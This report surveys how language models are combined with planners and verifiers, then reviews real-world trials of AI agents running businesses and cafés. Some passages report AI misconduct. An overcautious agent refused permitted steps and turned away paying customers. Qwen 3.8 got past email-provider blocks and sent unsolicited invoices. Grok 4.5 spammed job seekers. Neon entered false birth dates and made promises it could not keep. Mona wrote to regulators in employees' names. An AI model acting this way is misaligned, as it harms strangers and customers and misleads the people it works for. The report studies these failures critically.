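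| Arrangement | What the model writes | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and verify | a plan | checks the plan and returns errors |
| Translate | a formal description of the problem | finds the plan |
| Write a heuristic | a program that estimates the distance to the goal | searches, guided by the estimates |
| Step through a simulator | one action at a time | carries out the action and shows the new state |

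### Proposing plans to a verifier

The best-known system of the first type is LLM-Modulo, from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The language model writes a candidate plan, and a set of critics checks it. Some critics are programs that run the plan against a formal model of the task, and others can be people. If a critic finds a problem, the software adds it to a new prompt and the language model tries again. This repeats until every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

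At minute 20, the model might propose sending van 1 back through A and the depot. The verifier returns an error because the van would arrive after the clinic closes. The model then proposes the road through E, and the verifier accepts that plan. The verifier blocks every plan that breaks one of its rules, but it can't ensure that the model ever proposes a good one.

The error messages may matter less than the extra attempts. A model that often proposes valid plans will probably produce one within a few attempts, even if the verifier only accepts or rejects each plan. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the gains came from repeated sampling with an outside verifier, not from the criticism itself.

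The verifier has to be a separate program because, according to *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), models that check their own plans accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a critic in which a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the first could carry it out. Illegal actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic's rejections also used up the limited number of calls, so 15% of runs ended without an answer, compared with 0.6% without the critic. The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models without extended reasoning, and a reasoning model might be a better critic. The researchers recommend a sound validator instead, but they didn't test whether the models would recover after receiving its error messages.

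### From a sentence to a plan

In the second arrangement, the model describes the task in PDDL or as a constraint program, and a solver finds the plan. In PDDL, a domain file defines the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Suppose the dispatcher writes, "A van can hand over a parcel at the address on its label, as long as the customer hasn't closed." The model could translate this into the following action.

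```
(:action hand-over
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?c - customer)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?c) (in ?p ?v) (for ?p ?c)
                     (<= (clock ?v) (closes ?c)))
  :effect (and (delivered ?p) (not (in ?p ?v))))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with particular parcels, vans and customers. The preconditions require that the van is at the customer's address, the parcel is in the van, the parcel is for that customer, and the van's clock hasn't passed closing time. A second action, drive, moves a van along an open road and adds the driving minutes to its clock.

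The problem file for minute 20 puts van 1 at B with the clinic's parcel on board, sets its clock to 20 and the clinic's closing time to 50, and lists the open roads, which no longer include the one from B to C. The goal is for the clinic's parcel to be delivered. A planner that handles numbers can then return this plan, which gets the van to the clinic at minute 45.

```
(drive van-1 b e)
(drive van-1 e c)
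(hand-over parcel-c van-1 c)
```

A small omission in the translation can make the plan wrong. If the model leaves out the condition that the parcel is for that customer, the shortest plan is to hand over the clinic's parcel at B, where the van already is. If it leaves out the closing time, the route that arrives at minute 60 becomes valid too. In both cases the planner would return a plan without warning.

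### How accurate the translations are

Models translate requests into planning problems very accurately when the rules are supplied and the request states every fact. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had models build the problem file through tool calls. Each call declares an object, a starting fact or a goal, or undoes an earlier declaration. A modelling program checks every call against the domain's rules and shows the model the current file. It blocked 1,612 of 92,845 calls.

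The tool-call method was tested on 2,550 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Qwen 3.5 (122 billion parameters) got all but 6 problem files exactly right, and GPT-OSS (120 billion) all but 15. Only 2 of the plans from Qwen's files and 12 from GPT-OSS's were invalid. When the models wrote each file all at once instead of through tool calls, they got about 180 and 141 wrong, respectively. Accuracy with tool calls showed no clear decline as problems grew to more than 350 declarations.

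These are among the strongest results in this report, but the task was narrow. A program generated the requests from templates, so the model only had to convert each phrase into a declaration. In real requests, a single phrase can require many declarations. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. One short sentence can describe this, but the PDDL takes tens of thousands of lines.

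Gemini 3 Flash correctly translated every Blocksworld problem of up to 100 blocks from ordinary descriptions into PDDL, the input language for planning software. When the three models tested wrote the plans themselves, all fell to 20% accuracy or less by 30 blocks. With compact descriptions of a sandwich-making task for 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash translated 80% of problems correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%, but neither could complete the task for 1,000 children. To solve this, Jiang and colleagues have the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. With this method, the best models got every problem in the main test right.

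However, the planner often crashed or ran out of time on problems of this size, so the researchers compared the PDDL with a reference file instead of running the plans. Even if a model translated a depot problem with 60 parcels and 20 vans perfectly, there could still be too many combinations for the planner to search.

Writing the rules themselves is much harder. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand, including a laundromat and a pizza kitchen, and asked nine models to write the PDDL actions from short descriptions. On the easy and medium domains, around nine in ten of the files ran. To check whether the rules were right, the researchers generated plans from the model's version and from their own, then tested each set of plans under the other version's rules. The best model, GPT-5-mini, matched only 4 or 5 of the 16 domains.

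Some of these mismatches probably arose because the shortest descriptions gave only an action's name and parameters, which can fit several reasonable sets of rules. When the description also listed the conditions that each action uses up, GPT-5-mini's score for preconditions rose from about 66 to 81 out of 100. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, a firm's written instructions are often just as incomplete, and someone has to fill the gaps correctly.

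In the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was rules that allowed too much, like the hand-over action without the address. Models also had trouble finding such faults in existing rules. On yes-or-no questions, they noticed a missing condition 70.5% of the time and an extra one 83% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

### Translators that solve the problem themselves

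A reasoning model that is supposed to leave the search to a solver often works out the answer first. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 translations of calendar, meeting, logic-puzzle and Blocksworld problems by three reasoning models. The models wrote either a Python program to do the search or a formal description for a solver. In 85% of cases, the reasoning included solving the problem by assigning and testing values, which took up 24% of all the reasoning text.

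Most of this work was redundant, because the program usually worked out the answer again. But 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of their answer from the reasoning. In the depot example, such a program might print "go through E" without comparing any routes. The output may be right, but no solver has checked it. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that just printed an answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that ran their own search.

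Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the numbers and names worked much better. The prompt might call the closing time T1 and the driving time D1, and the program receives the real values only when it runs. This reduced the behaviour by 97%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. One of the two models, Qwen, wrote 54% more reasoning overall, in some cases because it was trying to handle values it couldn't see.

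### Heuristics written as code

In the third arrangement, the model helps a planner search faster. A heuristic is a function that estimates how many actions remain between a state and the goal. Greedy search always explores the state with the lowest estimate next. At the depot, a simple heuristic could add up, for each undelivered parcel, the number of roads between its van and its customer, plus one for the handover. A poor heuristic wastes time but can't make the plan invalid, because the search program still applies the rules.

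Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave a model the PDDL rules of a domain, two example problems, and sample heuristics for two other domains. They had it write 25 heuristics in Python, tested them on training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. A search program then used that heuristic on new problems, which were usually much larger. In Blocksworld, the training problems had at most 29 blocks and the test problems up to 488.

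Heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 problems across eight domains, compared with 324 for the best standard heuristic and 371 for the best machine-learned one. R1's heuristics ran in a slow Python planner, while the others ran in fast C++ code. Slides for a conference talk by Corrêa and colleagues appear to show that R1 solved 174 of the same problems when it wrote the plans itself. R1's heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, and each can be reused for any number of later problems.

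In Blocksworld and Spanner, R1's heuristics solved 136 problems and the best standard heuristic solved 74. On the other six domains combined, R1's heuristics solved 237 and the standard one solved 250, though part of that deficit may come from the slower planner R1's heuristics ran on. The method therefore helps most where a domain has structure that general heuristics miss, such as the one-way corridor in Spanner.

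Writing heuristics doesn't require PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust programs for both the rules of the task and the heuristic, which makes it possible to plan for tasks that are hard to express in PDDL. When Claude models wrote job-shop schedulers for Albrecht and colleagues, they also wrote the search program.

### Stepping through a simulator

The fourth arrangement leaves the search to the model but lets it try out actions. Göbel and colleagues built PyPDDLEngine, which gives the model seven tools, including ones that list the legal actions, carry out one action, and return to the start if the model gets stuck. The model sees the new state after each action.

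The test used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 Blocksworld problems, with three minutes for each. In the comparison condition, the model wrote complete plans and a validator checked them. After each failure, the model started over without being told what went wrong.

| Method | Solved, out of 102 | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 87 | none |
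| Model steps through the simulator | 68 | 254,796 |
| Model writes whole plans and retries | 65 | 44,705 |

The three-problem difference between the model's two methods is too small to mean much, especially with one run per problem, but stepping used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. While stepping, the model also declared six problems unsolvable, four of which it solved by writing whole plans.

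Göbel and colleagues think stepping helped so little because the simulator confirms that a move was legal but doesn't show whether it brought the goal closer, whereas a failed software test shows a programming agent what is wrong. They suggest testing this by adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but they haven't done so yet. The explanation is plausible and fits the results with Schema, the ARC-AGI-3 harness, whose scores fell when researchers removed its search program.

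The model solved five of the 15 problems on which Fast Downward ran out of time, so running all three methods would have solved 92 of the 102 problems. A firm that needs only a valid plan could run a planner and a model side by side and use whichever finishes first.

### What the software can't check

A solver guarantees its answer only for the problem as written, so the answer can still be wrong if the description doesn't match the real situation. Having a program search for the answer independently of the model's reasoning doesn't remove this risk. In Amonkar and colleagues' study, 84 programs ran their own search after the model's reasoning had reached a wrong answer, and 37 of them printed the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model had misread the problem both times.

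A dispatcher could test a translated model against records of past deliveries. If the model's rules reject a route that a van drove, they are too strict. But the records contain few invalid routes, so this test would seldom reveal rules that are too loose, the most common fault in ALPSBench's hard domains.

A planner works only from the description it is given, so a missing constraint or action can cause errors. If nobody mentions the driver's break, the planner will schedule deliveries through it. If the description doesn't include phoning the clinic as an action, the planner will report that no plan exists once van 1 has turned back to A, even though a solution is available. Saraiva and Kirste say that their method still needs testing on ambiguous and incomplete requests.

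Some changes during execution are easy to handle. When the road from B to C closes, the software deletes one fact from the problem file and the planner runs again. Changes to the rules are harder. If the police let only vans without trailers through, the drive action needs a new precondition, and the language model has to identify this requirement and write it correctly.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* includes prompts for this situation. After an action fails, the model rewrites the PDDL files from that point on, and it can extend them as it learns more. The conservative planning prompt tells it to aim for a smaller goal if it doesn't know enough. At B, that goal could be to find out whether the road to E is open. But the model can rarely tell from a failure alone what caused it. If van 1 hasn't left B, the road may be closed, the van may have broken down, or the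 driver may have missed the message, and each requires a different change to the files.

### Does success show that the model can plan?

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* argues that they can do neither. On this view, the model guesses at plans and a verifier ensures that the final one is correct, so a good final plan doesn't prove that the model can plan. The LLM-Modulo paper likewise uses models without assuming that they can plan or verify. The argument is strongest when the model only translates the problem into an input file for a planner, because the model may never consider a single route, and the planner would find the same plan if a person had typed the file.

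Also, a verifier can only select from the plans it receives. If a planner has four legal moves at each step, there are about 268 million sequences of 14 moves, the average plan length for the ten easiest problems in the PyPDDLEngine test. Random proposals would almost never pass. When Claude Haiku 4.5 solved a problem by writing whole plans, it needed a median of two attempts, so its success must have depended mostly on its own proposals and not on the verifier's filtering. Göbel and colleagues suspect that it was recalling familiar Blocksworld solutions. That would make the result weak evidence about unfamiliar problems, but the plans would still have come from the model.

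Planning also includes deciding what counts as an action, a constraint or a goal, which is the part a solver can't do. A model that translates the dispatcher's request correctly has shown that it can set up a planning problem, even if it couldn't solve one. R1's heuristics are evidence of an ability between setting up a problem and solving it, because they contain general knowledge of what makes progress in a domain, but the search program chooses the moves.

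These systems can therefore succeed at planning as a whole, but how much their success shows about the model's own reasoning depends on which part of the work the model did. An experiment could measure the model's contribution by keeping the verifier and replacing the model with a much simpler source of proposals. If the success rate hardly fell, most of the success would be due to the verifier and the repeated attempts.

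## Results with real money and real clients

A verifier or solver checks a plan only against the description it receives. When an agent runs a real business, its bank balance and the responses of customers and suppliers show how well its plans work. Several small trials of this kind have taken place since 2025, most of them by Andon Labs.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Make Me a Million-Bench, in which Andon Labs had three models each think up and run five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, a website, email and a browser, and the agent could start other agents to help. The agent could not write to strangers, and it had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The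 fifteen businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money.

In the table, spending is revenue plus losses, added up over a model's five businesses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
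| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Fable earned nearly all its revenue from two businesses. One sold energy-code reports to builders who needed permits, and made four sales worth $316. The other printed funeral programmes on the day of the order. It made two sales worth $338 but spent about $841 to get them, so it had the largest loss of the fifteen businesses.

All twelve sales came through Google ads. Fable spent about $156 for each sale, and the average sale brought in $63. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for shops run by people at about 4%. At that rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales. With the same average sale and no extra delivery costs, Fable's businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013. But 4% may be too high a standard, because a three-day-old shop without reviews might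 convert few visitors whoever runs it.

Andon Labs concludes that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. The first claim rests on the trial's measurements, while "getting close" is a judgement that fits Fable's figures better than Neon's. Both claims leave out the fees for running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

### Why the most cautious model came first

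GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that spent none of the $1,000 would have scored higher on the benchmark than all fifteen businesses.

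A 77-hour limit favours this strategy because new businesses usually spend before they earn. Suppose a shop spends $200 on its launch and then makes $20 a day. After 77 hours it is $136 behind an agent that did nothing. It catches up on the tenth day, and after a month it is $400 ahead. The trial stopped too early to show whether any of the fifteen would have followed this path.

The ranking is also partly due to chance. Based on the spread of the published losses, the $113 gap between Astra and Fable is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been $128. Astra's lead over Neon is about three times its standard error, so it is more likely to be real, though Astra may have led only because it spent less.

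The trial provides evidence about setting up a business, which involves many dependent steps. The agents chose products, built websites, bought advertising and took payments. The trial provides much less evidence about revising a plan in response to results, because ten of the businesses sold nothing and the agents running them learned little about what customers would buy. Even four sales in three days would not have taught them much more.

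It also recorded how the agents handled obstacles from forms and customers. Neon completed tasks that the other two passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. Neon was the most independent of the three partly because it was the least honest, and a test that counted only finished steps would have rewarded it.

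### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial with fewer rules. Seven models each got $300, an unrestricted computer, a bank account, email, a way to take card payments and 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

None of the agents earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on model fees. They made 27,053 tool calls and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Waiting makes sense when orders are on the way, but these agents had no customers.

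Two agents caused real harm. Qwen 3.8 emailed the owners of public software projects, offering to check their code. When its email provider blocked it, it paid for a second service and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it too. It then found that the payment company Stripe emails an invoice to whoever is billed, and sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and advertised a CV-writing service to them so persistently that one complained publicly. It also sent $81 of unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled all the invoices.

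In a narrow sense, Qwen was planning interactively. It met an obstacle and found another way to its goal, as the dispatcher does when the road from B to C closes. But a sending limit exists to stop unwanted mail, so getting around it is more like driving around a police barrier. The model's written reasoning considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was a legitimate sales action. More reasoning about how to reach customers wouldn't have helped, because the model had rated this way of reaching them too highly.

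In an earlier trial by the same company, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working iPhone app with 61 users for 24 hours and had $350 to spend. It made several useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 left. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes model fees.

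### Vending shops in offices

Andon Labs' real vending machines came before these trials and give the agents an easier start, since the customers already work in the building. Anthropic began in early 2025 with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a payment tablet in its San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. According to Particle News, it ran the shop for a month, sold goods below cost, including tungsten cubes, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April it insisted it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. The shop lost value, and Anthropic decided it would not hire Claude for the job.

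Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents make all business decisions, and Andon Labs' staff help with ordering, as well as physical tasks such as restocking, for a fee. The fee means that human help at least appears in the accounts, as it does in few other trials.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic gave Claudius software for keeping customer records and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and the business stabilised and then improved. The Decoder reports that a second agent acted as chief executive to enforce price discipline. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the arrangement's overall results were mixed. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase, adds that the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and that revenue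 at one point was $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000.

The model, the tools, the management and the locations all changed in the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic notes that there was no clean break between the phases. A firm choosing between paying for a better model and paying for a better stock system would learn little from the comparison.

Customers can also work together against a shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a machine at the *Wall Street Journal* that went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers may cheat, but the simulated customers mostly buy things or ask for refunds.

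### A shop that forgot its own rules

At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent had far more to manage. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and according to Slashdot, there were no customers when a reporter visited in September.

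In the best-documented failure, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs finally asked it to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

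Luna had the policy in memory all along and could apply it when asked, but nothing prompted it to check. The harness Schema solved a similar problem in ARC-AGI-3 by stopping the agent whenever a frame differed from its prediction. The same method would catch a late employee only if the agent had made a prediction about attendance. A manager with a monthly calendar reminder to review attendance might have noticed the lateness.

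Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the trial can't show how an agent would act as an employer with no person or company backing it.

### A café with 120 eggs and no stove

The Stockholm café, which opened in April 2026, has the fullest public record. Andon Labs gave a lease and a budget of about $21,000 to an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a competent start. Mona read the lease, listed tasks by priority, advertised jobs, rejected candidates without the right experience and hired two baristas. It sold 300 free-coffee vouchers to one customer for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it. In two weeks the café took in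 44,000 kronor, about $4,659. If that total includes both deals, they accounted for more than a quarter of it.

Mona did worse at the daily work. It missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 am, and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten separate orders with another supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery, and wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees.

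In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited length of text the model can process at once. Once an old order drops out of that text, the agent has no record of it. Shi and colleagues found a related weakness in their simulated fleet of vending machines, where models had trouble managing stock they had already committed to.

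Memory doesn't explain every mistake. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs that Mona ordered for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling too fast. In planning terms, the egg order failed because part of the state was hidden, and one question to a barista would have revealed it. The canned tomatoes solved the spoilage problem but broke a constraint that nobody had written down.

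The baristas cooked, served, caught errors and put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Their work helped keep the café open, so the café's results measure the agent and its staff together.

The published accounts of the café's finances are hard to reconcile. Landymore cites Associated Press figures showing that by mid-May it had sales of $5,700 and had spent more than $16,000 of its budget, a net outflow of over $10,000. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary by a software vendor, gives a loss of $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced Gemini with a GPT model. The gap may come from set-up purchases, which count as spending immediately but can serve the café for years.

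Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that its model fees equalled or exceeded its revenue on many days. Ten customers would each have to spend 310 kronor, far more than the price of a coffee and a pastry, to match the first two weeks' average of about 3,100 kronor a day.

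### Freelance projects judged against professionals

Unlike the shops, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) has a human result to compare with the agent's on each job. It collects 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the work the freelancer delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files, and it succeeds if human reviewers judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

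The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, and in October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is a very fast improvement, but a client who can't tell which projects succeeded still has to check all of them.

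Long projects require some interactive planning. An agent that builds a 3D model has to choose an order of work, look at what it has made and correct it, much as a programming agent does when its tests fail. But the test leaves out jobs that need teamwork or conversation with the client, so the agent can't ask what a vague brief means, and the client never changes their mind halfway through. The files don't change while the model reasons, and a bad draft only wastes time. The index is therefore strong evidence that reasoning models can plan and carry out long pieces of work outside mathematics and programming, but weak evidence about dispatch.

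Reviewers are also not the paying clients, who might accept worse work because it arrives in an hour or reject good work because it doesn't match the rest of a brochure.

Fable leads on this index but came twelfth in the vending simulation, and its real businesses lost money. These results may differ because doing a job is a different problem from finding someone to pay for it. Fable could produce a funeral programme within a day, but it could not find enough buyers to cover the cost of advertising.

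### Where simulations and real trials disagree

The leading models on Andon Labs' vending leaderboard all ended their simulated year with many times their starting money, but no real business described here has shown a lasting profit, except possibly the later office vending shops. Part of the difference is due to time. An agent three days into the simulation has probably paid for its first order and is waiting for the delivery, so it would also show a loss at 77 hours.

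Demand is probably a bigger difference. In the simulator, a sensibly stocked machine always has customers. The online businesses started with none and had to pay for advertising at market prices. The advertisements run by Bottleneck Labs' agents got 76 views in total. A model can be good at stocking and pricing, which the simulator tests, and still fail at a business where the hard part is attracting customers.

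The models also rank differently in the two tests, but this is weak evidence that the results conflict, because only Claude Fable 5.2 appears in both. The Gemini and GPT models in the real trial are different versions from those in the simulation. For example, the simulation tested GPT-6 Astra, while the real trial tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

The simulations predicted other problems well. Bottleneck Labs' agents idled for long periods, as o3-mini had in the original Vending-Bench. Simulated agents had lied to suppliers, and Neon made promises it couldn't keep. The failures that no simulator had included came mostly from the physical world and other people: the eggs, the barista's day off, the regulators, the reporters who emptied a vending machine and the job seekers who complained.

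According to ZenML, Andon Labs has developed digital clones, which copy the state of a real business into a simulation and run it forward from there. Researchers could then repeat the week of the 120 eggs many times with different models, which is impossible in a real café, and the models would have less reason to suspect a test. But once the copy starts running, its customers and suppliers are simulated, so the doubts about how realistic they are remain.

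### No depot to compare with

Single cases like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or why. Business at the café may have fallen because the novelty wore off, autumn arrived in Sweden, Andon Labs changed the model, or Mona manages it badly. Most new cafés run by people also struggle, and nobody opened a similar café nearby with a human manager and the same $21,000 for comparison.

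There seem to be no published field trials with a comparison group in which a reasoning model plans dispatch, supply chains, hospital schedules or military staff work. The radiotherapy study came close, but its 260 days were simulated. Firms that sell such systems have an interest in reporting improvements, and without a comparison group, a customer's before-and-after figures don't show how much of the change the system caused.

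Suppose a depot starts using a dispatch agent in February, and by May late deliveries have fallen from 8% to 6%. A vendor could truthfully report that lateness fell by a quarter. But if a similar depot without the agent went from 8% to 6.5% over the same months because the snow had cleared, the agent would account for only about half a percentage point of the improvement. Its share could be smaller still if dispatchers were quietly correcting its plans, as the baristas did with Mona's orders.
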